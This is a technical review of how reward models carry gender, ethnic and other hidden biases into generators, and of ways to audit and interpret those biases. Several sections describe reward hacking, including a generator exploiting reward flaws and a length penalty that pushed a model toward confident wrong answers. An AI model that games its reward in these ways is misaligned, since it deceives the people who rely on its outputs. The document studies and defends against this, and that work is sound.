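$$\text{PBS}_G = \frac{N_{\text{man}} - N_{\text{woman}}}{N_{\text{man}} + N_{\text{woman}}}$$

$\text{PBS}_G$ is zero when men and women appear equally often. If 8 of 10 videos show men and 2 show women, it is $(8-2)/10$, or 0.6. The share of men is $(1 + \text{PBS}_G)/2$. The next table gives this share alongside the published values.

| Reward used in training | Gender gap in the reward | PBS in the videos | Share of men |
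|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.80 | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 0.91 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 0.23 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 0.37 | 69% |

The videos shifted in the direction each reward favoured, and all three changes are statistically significant. Since the starting model and training method were the same, the choice of reward explains the differences between the copies. But the reward models differ in much more than their gender preference, so these results don't show that the gender preference itself caused the changes. No copy was trained with CLIP as the reward, a comparison that would have shown what the preference data added.

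All three rewards also made the person's apparent gender more consistent from frame to frame. With HPSv2.0, the share of videos in which every frame had the same gender label rose from 88.5% to 98.3%. Viewers would see more men, and fewer of the mid-video changes in apparent gender that might reveal that a video was generated.

VideoCrafter-2 was biased towards men before alignment training, showing them in about 88% of its videos. The bias didn't come from the video data, since women appear slightly more often than men in clips of these activities in WebVid-10M, a large collection of captioned videos used in pretraining. Cai and colleagues suspect it came from the text-to-image model that VideoCrafter-2 is built on.

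HPSv2.1 on its own greatly reduced the share of men, but comparing finished models from different developers would have suggested the opposite. T2V-Turbo, which was built on VideoCrafter-2 and aligned with HPSv2.1 and two other rewards, has a higher PBS than VideoCrafter-2, 0.83 against 0.76. Its developers also compressed the model to run in fewer steps. VCM-VC2, which had the compression but no reward, already scores 0.80, so more than half of the apparent effect of alignment could come from the compression.

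### Did White over-representation fall?

To measure ethnicity, Cai and colleagues requested videos of "a person" without naming any group. They used two measures. The first subtracts an equal share from the share $P_e$ of videos showing group $e$:

$$\text{RDS}_e = P_e - \frac{1}{7}$$

The second, Simpson's diversity index, is the chance that two videos picked at random show people from different groups:

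$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \sum_e P_e^2$$

If 9 of 10 videos show a White person and one shows an East Asian person, the RDS for White people is 0.90 − 0.14, or 0.76, and the SDI is 1 − (0.81 + 0.01), or 0.18.

The published results for VideoCrafter-2 and T2V-Turbo look contradictory. The RDS for White people fell from 0.691 in the first model to 0.638 in the second, which should mean more balance, but the SDI also fell, which means less balance. Cai and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between reducing bias and keeping variety.

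A simpler explanation is that the calculation divided by the number of groups with a listed score instead of by seven. That would explain why the paper gives values as low as −0.429. With seven groups, RDS can't go below −0.143, because no group can have a negative share. It would also explain why the scores listed for each model add up to zero even when some groups are missing. The table converts the published values to shares on this assumption.

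| Model | Published RDS, White | Groups listed | Implied White share | SDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCrafter-2 | 0.691 | 5 | 89% | 0.125 |
| T2V-Turbo | 0.638 | 4 | 89% | 0.112 |
| VCM-VC2 | 0.641 | 4 | 89% | 0.143 |
| VCM-VC2 with HPSv2.0 | 0.367 | 2 | 87% | 0.126 |
| VCM-VC2 with HPSv2.1 | 0.429 | 2 | 93% | 0.098 |
| VCM-VC2 with PickScore | 0.683 | 5 | 88% | 0.147 |

On this reading, T2V-Turbo shows White people as often as VideoCrafter-2. The RDS fell because one group disappeared from the videos, which raised the equal share from a fifth to a quarter. The paper's separate statistical analysis lists three groups and gives T2V-Turbo a different RDS, 0.555. That also converts to 89%, which is good evidence that the conversion is right.

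The conversion also changes the conclusions about individual rewards. Cai and colleagues say that HPSv2.1 reduced White over-representation, but the implied White share rose from 89% to 93%. They say that HPSv2.0 reinforced the model's preference for White people, but the implied share fell slightly. These changes are all small, and none of the changes in SDI is statistically significant. The safest conclusion is that nearly nine in ten videos showed White people before alignment training, and that none of the rewards changed that share by much.

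### Reversing the labels

The strongest evidence that reward data can change a generator comes from an experiment by Cai and colleagues. They built two preference datasets from the same FLUX pictures, pairing a man and a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same activity. One dataset always marked the man as better and the other the woman. With 42 activities, seven ethnic groups, and 100 pictures of each gender for each combination, this gave $42 \times 7 \times 100 \times 100$, or 2.94 million pairs. Both datasets also included about 538,000 ordinary pairs without faces.

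The reward model trained to prefer men had a gender gap of +1.53, and the one trained to prefer women had a gap of −0.74. Training VCM-VC2 with the reward model that preferred men raised the share of men in its output from 90% to 98%, while training it with the one that preferred women lowered the share to 65%. The two runs differed only in the labels on the man-woman pairs, so the labels caused the difference between the generators.

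This shows that a bias in preference data can pass to a generator, but not how much of an existing generator's bias came from such data. The labels here favoured one gender in every pair, whereas real raters have weaker preferences that vary with the activity. Cai and colleagues suggest mixing the two kinds of pairs to find a balance. Training on several such mixtures would also show how strong a bias in the data must be before it affects the videos.

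The size of a reward's gender gap poorly predicts the size of its effect. HPSv2.1, with a gap of only −0.10, reduced the share of men more than the reward built to prefer women, which had a gap of −0.74. This may be because rescaling the scores hides how strongly each reward influences training, or because HPSv2.1 favours women indirectly. Mannering and colleagues found that attractiveness was its strongest correlate and that optimising for it made faces more feminine. A test that compares average scores for men and women in FLUX pictures could miss much of this indirect preference.

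Cai and colleagues chose not to train a neutral reward, arguing that it would reinforce the generator's existing imbalance. The formula for the optimum under a penalty instead predicts that a neutral reward would preserve the imbalance without making it worse, because equal rewards for men and women leave their odds unchanged. Real training may not match the formula, which is a reason to run the experiment.

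### Correcting the scores instead

Changing the data means training a new reward model. Mannering and colleagues tried a cheaper correction that leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score $S$ according to the estimated attractiveness $A$ of the face:

$$\hat S = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1$$

They choose the two numbers $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ to minimise

$$L = \lVert S - \hat S \rVert^2 + \lambda\, I(A; \hat S)$$

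where $I$ is the mutual information, which is zero when knowing the attractiveness of a face tells you nothing about its adjusted score. The first term keeps the new scores close to the old ones, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims.

Suppose $\beta_0$ is −0.5 and $\beta_1$ is zero. A picture with a score of 8.0 and an attractiveness of 0.9 drops to 7.55, while one with a score of 7.8 and an attractiveness of 0.3 drops to 7.65, so the less attractive face now ranks higher.

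The researchers fitted the correction on 1,000 pictures from each of five generators and tested it on another 9,000 from each. For HPSv3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between score and attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. It also fell for every other combination of reward model and generator, usually below 0.1.

Subtracting a multiple of attractiveness should lower the correlation, so this is a fairly easy test to pass. The correction also depends on the network that estimates attractiveness, which was trained on particular people's ratings of mostly celebrity faces and matched the celebrity labels only 81% of the time. If that network rates some ethnic groups as less attractive, the correction will raise their scores for a reason unrelated to picture quality. The researchers tested the adjusted scores on finished pictures, not as a reward for training. A generator trained on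 them might still learn to flatter faces in ways the network doesn't count as attractiveness.

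## Finding preferences that nobody thought to test

Mannering and colleagues could correct reward scores for attractiveness because they had thought to measure it, but researchers don't anticipate every preference. When Ma and colleagues trained an image generator with HPS v2 as the reward, the generator tended to add meaningless accessories, decorative spots of light and objects that the prompt hadn't mentioned. They noticed this only in the trained generator's pictures.

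Reward models for text also have unexpected biases. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five strong models and found the familiar biases involving length, flattery and overconfidence. It also found two new biases, involving the style of particular language models and the order of the answers.

A search for unknown preferences has to start from something broader than a list of suspected ones. It can start from every possible answer, from explanations that a language model proposes, or from the ordinary variation in what users and models write. Researchers developed all three approaches on text. No versions seem to exist yet for reward models that take images, although parts of the methods would carry over.

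### Scoring every one-token answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This produced a complete ranking of one-token answers for each model. The rankings covered about 128,000 tokens for reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of computer code.

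Two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, ranked the tokens very differently. The Gemma-based model put "LOVE" first and slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The Llama-based model put "freedom" first and mostly fragments of code at the bottom. Each also gave one of its lowest scores to a word for a minority group, "blacks" in one case and "homosexuals" in the other. The researchers suspect that such words appear mostly in rejected answers in the training data, but they didn't trace the words back to those answers.

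The reward models' rankings were compared with human rankings from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and ideas. The rank correlation averaged 0.29 between the visitors and a reward model, and 0.55 between two reward models. The visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd of more than 7,000 items, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average. The visitors weren't a representative sample, and the site showed them pictures that the reward models didn't receive.

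Asking for the "worst" thing instead of the "greatest" did not simply reverse the ranking of tokens. Many tokens scored badly on both questions, and a few, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. For "greatest", scores rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones in eight of the ten models. For "worst", scores on average changed more steeply among negative words, though only five models showed this pattern. Christian and colleagues suggest that reward models may learn finer distinctions among good answers than among harmful ones because raters usually pick the better of two answers, not the worse.

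Common words also tended to score higher. For "best", this held in all ten models, but positive words are more common in English, and after an adjustment for sentiment it held in only two. The evidence for a bias towards common words is stronger for "worst", where the pattern held in seven models before the adjustment and eight after.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, traced the split between "love" and "freedom" to the underlying language models. Over 54 wordings of the question, Llama-based reward models favoured words about individual achievement, and Gemma-based ones favoured words about relationships. When the researchers trained reward models from both bases on identical data, the gap narrowed early in training but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. It took about 100,000 preference pairs or more to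 offset the gap, and that many did not close the gap between a Qwen-based reward model and either of the others. HPSv3 and Skywork-VL Reward both start from Qwen models, so an auditor who examined only their preference data could miss preferences inherited from Qwen.

The 2026 experiments also extended exhaustive scoring to implicit rewards. The plain log ratio of two models' probabilities can be huge for a junk token that neither would ever write, so the researchers weight it by the token's average probability:

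$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the token's probabilities under the first and second model. A token that goes from 0.2 to 0.4 scores 0.21, while one that goes from a trillionth to a billionth scores almost zero, even though its log ratio is ten times as large. To test the weighted score, they fine-tuned a model to favour ten words about authority, and the score recovered those words better than the alternatives they tried.

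Nobody can score every possible sentence, so to find longer answers, the researchers in the 2025 work swapped tokens to raise the score. Many of the results were ungrammatical and full of emoji. They show what the reward model would score highly, but a language model trained under a penalty might never write them.

### Proposing explanations and testing them

A claim such as "this reward model scores confident answers higher" can be tested by rewriting an answer to sound more confident and scoring it again. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) automated both proposing such claims and testing them. One language model read answers and their scores and proposed attributes, and another rewrote answers with and without each attribute. An attribute counted as a bias if it raised the average reward but made Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judge, less likely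 to prefer the answer. The most promising attributes were varied and tested again in further rounds.

The search found by accident that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading text reward model, prefers three spaces between words in answers about political opinions. One sampled answer contained a typo, so the search first proposed spelling errors, which lowered the reward. Repeated words lowered it further, but extra spaces raised it. The search also found that the reward model favoured unsourced quotations from officials about made-up events. This led the researchers to test invented detail in general, which raised the score by 2.52 on average.

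*What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025) describes a similar search of the preference data. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks text representations into features people can try to name, to list how paired answers differ. It then checks which differences predict the labels.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write the explanations. Given a prompt and two answers, and told which answer the reward model scored higher, the explainer lists a few behaviours that might account for the gap. It first learns to imitate examples from GPT-4o. It then proposes several explanations for each pair, and another language model tests them by rewriting both answers. If an explanation is right, adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower its score.

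Suppose a confident answer scores 3.0 and a hedged one 2.0. If the hedged answer rises to 2.6 when rewritten confidently, and the confident one falls to 2.5 when hedged, the explanation passes. DPO then trains the explainer to prefer explanations that passed both tests over ones that didn't.

On 300 new pairs for each of three text reward models, even the best explainers passed both tests only 41% to 48% of the time, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without this training. The evaluation used a different language model for rewriting than the training did, which makes it less likely that the explainer had merely learned one rewriter's habits.

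From 50 answer pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues drew six mechanisms that might raise the score without improving the answer.

| Mechanism | Change to the answer |
|---|---|
| Verbosity padding | The same content at greater length |
| Polished prestige style | More formal or technical wording |
| Contextual mirroring | Details repeated from the question |
| Scope broadening | Related uses that the user didn't ask about |
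| Assertive decisiveness | Firmer wording, such as "should" for "can" |
| Credibility through quantified uncertainty | A precise range or level of confidence |

These may not be six separate preferences. Five of the six rewrites illustrated in the paper also make the answer longer, so a preference for length could explain several of them. But the broader list of preferences for the same reward model includes direct answers without digression, which is nearly the opposite of padding. The two preferences may apply to different questions, but 50 pairs are too few to show which.

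To repair a reward model, the researchers inserted one of these mechanisms into the rejected answer of an ordinary preference pair, then trained the model to keep ranking the preferred answer higher. As a control, they trained on the same amount of ordinary preference data. The table gives scores on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to reward hacking.

| Reward model | Original | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
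|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

Ordinary data alone produced more than half of each gain. The targeted data made a clearer difference on JudgeBiasBench, where it raised RM-Mistral-7B's score from 69.0 to 74.5, while ordinary data raised it to 70.1. General judging ability changed little. He and colleagues tested the repaired reward models only on benchmarks and didn't train a language model against them.

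### Testing ordinary variation

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts from ten changes that occur in everyday use. Five alter the prompt by adding typos, odd spacing, emphasis marks, an irrelevant username, or an irrelevant web link. The other five alter the answers through synonyms, extra length, Markdown formatting, translation, or translation combined with formatting. The list is still fixed, but nobody has to guess beforehand whether a reward model favors or penalizes a change.

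For each preference pair $i$, the auditor computes the Bradley-Terry probability that the reward model gives to the better answer, before and after the change. Call the drop $d_i$. With $\bar d$ for the average drop over $N$ pairs and $s$ for its standard deviation, the test statistic and the effect size are

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt{N}}, \qquad e = \frac{\bar d}{s}$$

If the change had no systematic effect, a drop would be as likely as a rise of the same size. The auditor therefore flips the signs of the $d_i$ at random $B$ times and counts how many times, $c$, the flipped data give a $t$ at least as large as the original $t$. The p-value is $(c+1)/(B+1)$.

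If the probability falls by 0.05 on average over 100 pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.20, then $t$ is 2.5 and $e$ is 0.25. If 70 of 9,999 random flips produce a result at least as extreme, the p-value is 0.0071. The reward model fails if the p-value is below the chosen threshold and the effect size is above the auditor's chosen margin. A correction then limits false alarms from running many tests.

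The effect size depends on how consistent the drop is as well as how large it is. A drop of only 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.01 gives an effect size of 1.0, four times that of the example, although it would change almost no rankings. An auditor should therefore report the average drop too.

Zang and colleagues tested 26 models on chat questions from RM-Bench, a text benchmark. Translating the answers significantly lowered the confidence of 22 models, and substituting synonyms did so for 20. Even an irrelevant web link after the prompt lowered it for 13. The changes had much less effect on maths and code.

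The web link result shows the clearest fault, since the link has nothing to do with either answer. The results for synonyms and translation are harder to judge because Zang and colleagues present these rewrites as equivalent in meaning but also say the rewrites alter the "semantic core" of the answers. If a synonym blurs the difference between a good answer and a bad one, the reward model should be less confident.

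They also checked whether the audit predicts what happens in training. They chose five reward models that had done well in the audit and five that had done badly, and trained Llama3-8B twice with each, once on clean data and once with the audited kinds of changes mixed in. GPT-5 then compared the two versions in each pair. The worse a reward model had done in the audit, the less often the version trained with the changes won, with a rank correlation of −0.881. This is stronger evidence than a benchmark score, but it comes from only ten reward models, and picking them from both ends of the range tends to inflate the correlation.

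### When correcting one bias strengthens another

After an audit finds a bias, the natural response is to subtract it from the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show how this can go wrong. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on a text reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, \frac{n}{100}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer. As they raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence went up from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence where they had started, so the penalty caused the change.

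Their explanation is that caveats take up words. Suppose a careful answer of 120 tokens scores 10.0 and a blunt, wrong one of 70 tokens scores 9.0. At $\lambda = 4$, the scores become 5.2 and 6.2, so training favours the blunt answer. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so an evaluation that relied on it would not have detected the damage.

Auditing a corrected reward on a fixed set of answers can fail to reveal that training will introduce a new bias. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four cases with the same reward, correction, audit answers and true answer quality. Only the reference model differs, so any score computed on the audit answers is identical in all four cases. After training, one case improves without a new bias, another improves but gains a new bias, a third swaps one bias for another without improving, and the last gets worse without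 a new bias. The outcomes differ because the optimum under a penalty depends on the reference model, which the audit doesn't examine.

The proof doesn't show how often this happens in practice. The researchers reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none came with enough information to rule it out. Quality fell in at least one setting for five of them, including the one Fein and colleagues had proposed themselves.

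An auditor who wants to act on a finding should therefore train one model on the original reward and another on the corrected one, then compare their outputs. Best-of-N selection can replace the training and needs less compute. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two different reference models and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. These measures can catch only the biases that someone tracks, so it makes sense to run an open-ended search on the new outputs too.

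### What changes with images

Exhaustive scoring needs little adaptation for a reward model that judges text answers about images. An auditor could show the model a portrait with a request for one word to describe the person, have it score every token as the answer, and repeat this with matched portraits. Comparing the rankings would avoid the unknown quantity that depends on the image, and could reveal associations that nobody had listed.

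An auditor can't test every possible picture as they could every entry in a vocabulary, because even an 8-by-8 grid of black and white pixels has about 18 quintillion versions. They can instead adjust the pixels directly by following the gradient of the score, but *Training-Free Reward-Guided Image Editing via Trajectory Optimal Control* (2025) reports that doing so with ImageReward left the picture mostly unchanged and added severe artefacts. Like the strings of emoji, such a picture exposes a weakness in the scorer without showing which ordinary pictures it favours. Searching through a generator's starting noise, as ReNO does, avoids some of this problem, but it can find only preferences for things the generator can draw.

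Testing proposed explanations would require editing pictures instead of rewriting text, and Xu's experiment suggests that some scorers penalise almost any edit. Suppose a scorer adds 0.2 for an accessory but subtracts 0.3 from any edited picture. Adding the accessory then changes the score by −0.1, and removing it changes the score by −0.5. The scorer does favour the accessory, but this preference fails the two-way test because adding the accessory lowers the score. Subtracting the second change from the first and halving the result gives the correct value of 0.2, provided both edits carry the same penalty.

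A vision-language model would also have to propose the explanations, and it can't propose a texture or small distortion that it doesn't detect. Some faults are missing penalties rather than preferences. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training on widely used rewards kept producing malformed structures, which the rewards failed to penalise. An auditor could test for this by adding a visible defect to an image, such as a sixth finger, and checking whether the score falls.

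The paired test from *Reward Auditor* would transfer most easily, with changes such as recompression or slight shifts in brightness. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained with added noise and random changes to brightness, contrast and colour, to make it less sensitive to them. The system also penalises kinds of reward hacking that its developers had already observed. As with the length penalty, the only way to tell whether the generator has shifted to exploiting something else is to examine the pictures it produces after retraining.

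## Breaking a reward into parts, words, regions and internal features

Unexpected preferences are hard to find partly because a reward model returns a single number. *ImageDoctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two pictures with the same score, one attractive but far from the prompt, the other true to the prompt but with unrealistic artefacts. A developer can't tell from the score alone which fault to fix.

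Researchers have tried to explain a reward model's score by building it from separate judgements, marking the words or image regions at fault, and tracing the score to features inside the network. Some have also edited the network's internal activity to remove a bias. An explanation is faithful if the score depends on the factors given in the explanation, and a plausible label isn't enough to establish that.

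### Scores built from separate judgements

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *VisionReward*, replaced the overall judgement of a picture with 61 yes-or-no questions on matters such as composition, fidelity and safety. Annotators answered the questions for 48,000 images, and a vision-language model learned to give the same answers. The reward is a weighted count of the "yes" answers:

$$R = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

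where $x_i$ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". To set the weights, the researchers fitted the Bradley-Terry formula to 44,000 human choices between pictures, with $R$ as the score.

Here is a made-up case with three questions and two pictures for the prompt "two brown horses beside a red fence":

| Question | Weight | Picture A | Picture B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the picture match the prompt? | 0.8 | Yes | No |
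| Are the bodies free of distortion? | 0.5 | No | Yes |
| Is the lighting good? | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Total | | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The totals are equal, but the generator that made picture A needs better anatomy, and the one that made picture B needs to follow prompts more closely.

VisionReward loses little accuracy by breaking its reward into parts. It agreed with human choices on 81.7% of pairs from HPDv2, compared with 83.3% for HPS v2. On 500 new pairs of images, it led PickScore by 59.5% to 57.6%, a gap too small to mean much in a test of that size. Its only clear lead was on six-second videos, where it reached 72.1% and the next best scorer 62.5%.

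Separate scores can also be used to filter training data. Xu and colleagues kept a preference pair for DPO only if the winner scored at least as high as the loser on every broad dimension. Choosing by total score alone broke this rule in 28% of pairs. The video generator CogVideoX-5B followed prompts slightly less well after ordinary DPO (its score fell from 1.733 to 1.697) and better after DPO with the rule (1.766). The videos contained less movement after both kinds of training. VisionReward itself supplied these scores, so viewers might not notice the same differences.

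The weighted sum shows exactly how the score is calculated, because nothing else enters it, but it is a less reliable guide to what people value. If sharp pictures are nearly always well lit, the regression can give the weight to either the sharpness question or the lighting question and predict choices equally well. The answers also come from an opaque network, which might answer "yes" to a question about hands because the whole picture looks polished. To test for this, an auditor could repair only the hands in a picture and see which answers change.

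Later systems learn or write the criteria too. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) collects candidate criteria from preference data, then fits their weights with a penalty on total size, which drives many weights to zero and leaves a short list of criteria that applies to every prompt. *RubricRM* (2026) instead writes new criteria and weights for each comparison, which suits prompts with unusual requirements. But it receives both pictures before writing either, so the weights could favour whichever picture it would have picked anyway. Writing the criteria and weights from the prompt alone would rule that out.

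### Marking the wrong words

When a long caption contains one invented object, a developer needs to know which words are wrong. *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2023) trained reward models to label sentences and parts of sentences. In *TLDR*, Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) did the same for individual tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

The training data started as correct captions and answers. A language model that didn't receive the image changed one fact in each, following a list of eight kinds of mistake, such as a wrong colour, count or position. The changed tokens were labelled "bad" and the rest "good". The reward model applies its scalar head to every token and rejects an answer if any token is bad, so the words it marks as bad are the actual reason for the rejection.

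On new edited captions, the better of two versions of the model labelled 98.9% of tokens correctly, but more than 95% of the tokens are good, so a model that marked every token as good would also score above 95%. Average precision on the bad tokens, which measures how well the model ranks them ahead of good ones, was 45.7%. This is far above chance but leaves many false alarms. On whole answers, the model was 88.2% accurate, compared with 86.7% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same data.

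The marks helped GPT-4V correct captions and made human annotators faster. Of 800 captions that GPT-4V wrote, the reward model flagged 25. With the marked words as guidance, GPT-4V improved 12 of them and made 2 worse, according to human raters. Without the marks, it improved 2 and made 2 worse. Three annotators took 33 seconds on average to correct a caption with the marks and 111 seconds without. Fu and colleagues didn't compare the quality of the two sets of corrections, and annotators who work from marks may check the unmarked words less carefully.

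As in POVID, the inserted mistakes may leave traces in the wording, which a token-level model could learn. Khanbayov and Kurban's image edits would test for this. If the text wrongly calls a red fence blue and the auditor edits the image to make the fence blue, a model that checks the image should stop marking "blue" as a mistake.

*Token Preference Optimization with Self-Calibrated Visual-Anchored Rewards for Hallucination Mitigation* (Gu, Wang and colleagues) computes a reward for each token without token labels. The method compares the model's predictions for the token given the real image and a corrupted copy, and uses the difference as the reward. This finds words that depend on the image, but those words may still be false. If a model misreads a red fence as blue, corrupting the image could also make it less likely to write "blue".

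Reinforcement learning methods have since adopted token-level rewards. Ordinary GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a correct final answer also reinforces any details the model misread before reaching it. *PRPO* (2026) gives extra credit to tokens that depend strongly on the image. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) uses Perceval, a reward model that extracts each claim about the image and compares it with the image. Training then penalises only the tokens in claims that Perceval judges false. Of the two, only Perceval checks whether the words are true, though it can also misread the image.

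### Marking faulty regions

In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) had annotators mark up 18,000 pictures from Pick-a-Pic. The annotators clicked on anything that looked implausible or didn't match the prompt. Each click covers a disc with a radius of one twentieth of the picture's height, and averaging the discs from three annotators gives a heatmap that is brightest where they agree. The annotators also marked the words of the prompt that the picture got wrong, and scored the picture's plausibility, match to the prompt, aesthetics and overall quality.

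A network trained on these data predicted plausibility scores with a correlation of 0.69. PickScore had a correlation of 0.01 with plausibility and 0.35 with match to the prompt. It therefore seems to barely penalize distorted bodies and impossible objects. The test may exaggerate this, because it compares scores across prompts, and PickScore's training constrains only the score differences between pictures for the same prompt.

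The heatmaps matched people's marks better for implausible regions (a correlation of 0.56) than for mismatches with the prompt (0.21). When an object is missing from an image, people marking the mismatch have no obvious place to click. The network also found only about a third of the prompt words that the images misrepresented.

These results now serve mainly as a baseline. ImageDoctor, trained on the same data, raised the average correlation across the four scores to 0.74, from 0.59 for the previous best model. Guo and colleagues also turned the heatmaps into a reward for training image generators. At height $h$ and width $w$ in picture $y$, the reward is

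$$R_D(y,h,w) = R(y) + R_P(y,h,w)$$

where $R$ is the score for the whole picture and $R_P$ is the score for that location.

Suppose one picture in a group of five has an overall reward of 0.9 and a six-fingered hand, and the group's average is 0.7. Ordinary training reinforces the whole picture, including the hand. If training instead subtracts 0.5 from the reward at the hand's location, where the other four pictures have no fault, the reward there is 0.4 and the group's average there is 0.6. Training then discourages the hand while still reinforcing the rest of the picture. The comparison is crude, since the same location may be a hand in one picture and sky in another, but the researchers got their best results with it.

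ImageDoctor also writes an explanation before it gives its scores. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the training examples for these explanations from the images and existing human annotations. Reinforcement learning then rewarded accurate boxes, scores and heatmaps, with no separate reward for the reasoning. An explanation may therefore match a score without having produced it.

A heatmap can match people's marks and still have no influence on the score. To test this, an auditor could repair the marked region, score the picture again, and compare the change in score with the change from redrawing an unmarked region of the same size. Liang and colleagues redrew marked regions, but they kept the version with the highest predicted plausibility, so a higher score was likely even if the heatmap had no influence on it. *RPO* (2025) uses heatmaps to write short editing instructions, which could be used to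 make the repairs in a fairer test.

### Sparse autoencoders inside a reward model

Words and regions locate a fault in the output. A sparse autoencoder looks for the reasons inside the reward model. It takes the network's activity at one layer, a vector $x$, and rewrites it as a longer vector $z$ in which most entries are zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b$$

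TopK keeps the $K$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices and the vector $b$ to make the reconstruction $\hat x$ as close to $x$ as possible. Each entry of $z$ is a feature, and a person or a language model tries to name it from the texts that activate it.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built such a network into a text reward model called SARM. They trained the autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, discarded all the later layers, and computed the reward directly from the features:

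$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this gives 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer. The researchers froze the autoencoder and trained the weights $w_i$ and the earlier layers on ordinary preference pairs. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a text benchmark, compared with 71.8 for a strong conventional reward model almost twice its size. The score fell to 68.4 when a randomly initialised layer replaced the autoencoder.

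GPT-4o named the features. Those with positive weights included "calculations and programming" and "ethical considerations", while "derogatory and offensive" and "harmful actions and advice" had negative weights. The published examples make some of these names doubtful. One text that activates the "ethical considerations" feature is a stock closing line inviting further questions, so the feature may partly respond to polite assistant phrasing. Two of the three examples for "calculations and programming" end with a boxed final answer, so that feature could partly reward finishing the problem.

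Zhang and colleagues also tested a safety feature by multiplying its weight by a constant. Scores rose for good answers to safety questions and hardly changed for all other answers. This confirms that the feature affects the score, as the formula guarantees, but doesn't establish that it favors good safety answers over bad ones. The other answers included bad answers to safety questions and all answers on other topics, so a rise among the bad safety answers could be hard to see. Scoring good and bad safety answers separately would show whether the feature distinguishes them or only responds to the topic of safety.

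*SparseRM*, by Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), leaves the language model unchanged. It finds features that are active more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones, or the reverse. A feature active in 60% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones gets a separation score of 0.4. The method keeps the top 128 features of each kind, measures how far the model's activity points in each of those 256 directions, and trains a small network to turn the measurements into a score. On truthfulness, it was more accurate than all the reward models it was compared with, with less than 1% of the trainable parameters. However, a feature can be selected because preferred answers are longer, and the extra network means the score is no longer a sum of feature contributions, as it is in SARM.

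### Reading images with text features

SARM and SparseRM handle only text. Features for images are harder to name, because a feature that responds to a picture of a dog could stand for dogs, for one breed or for running. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid this by reusing features that already have names from text. Their method, VISTA, trains a vision-language model's projector with an extra term in the loss:

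$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l \in M} \lVert \mathrm{SAE}_l(e_l) - e_l \rVert^2$$

Here $e_l$ is the language model's activity for the image patches at layer $l$, $M$ is the set of layers the method uses, and $\mathrm{SAE}_l$ is an autoencoder trained only on text. The second term pushes the projector to produce image vectors that the text features can reconstruct. With this term, the strongest features matched something visible in the image about three times as often.

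How often a feature activates on the object it represents depends on the vision encoder. With Gemma-2-2B as the language model, the patch that most activated an object's feature lay inside the object's bounding box 92.7% of the time with DINOv2, but only 20.1% with CLIP. Patch activations can therefore mislead anyone trying to locate what a CLIP-based scorer responds to, since a patch of background can activate the feature for a cat elsewhere in the picture.

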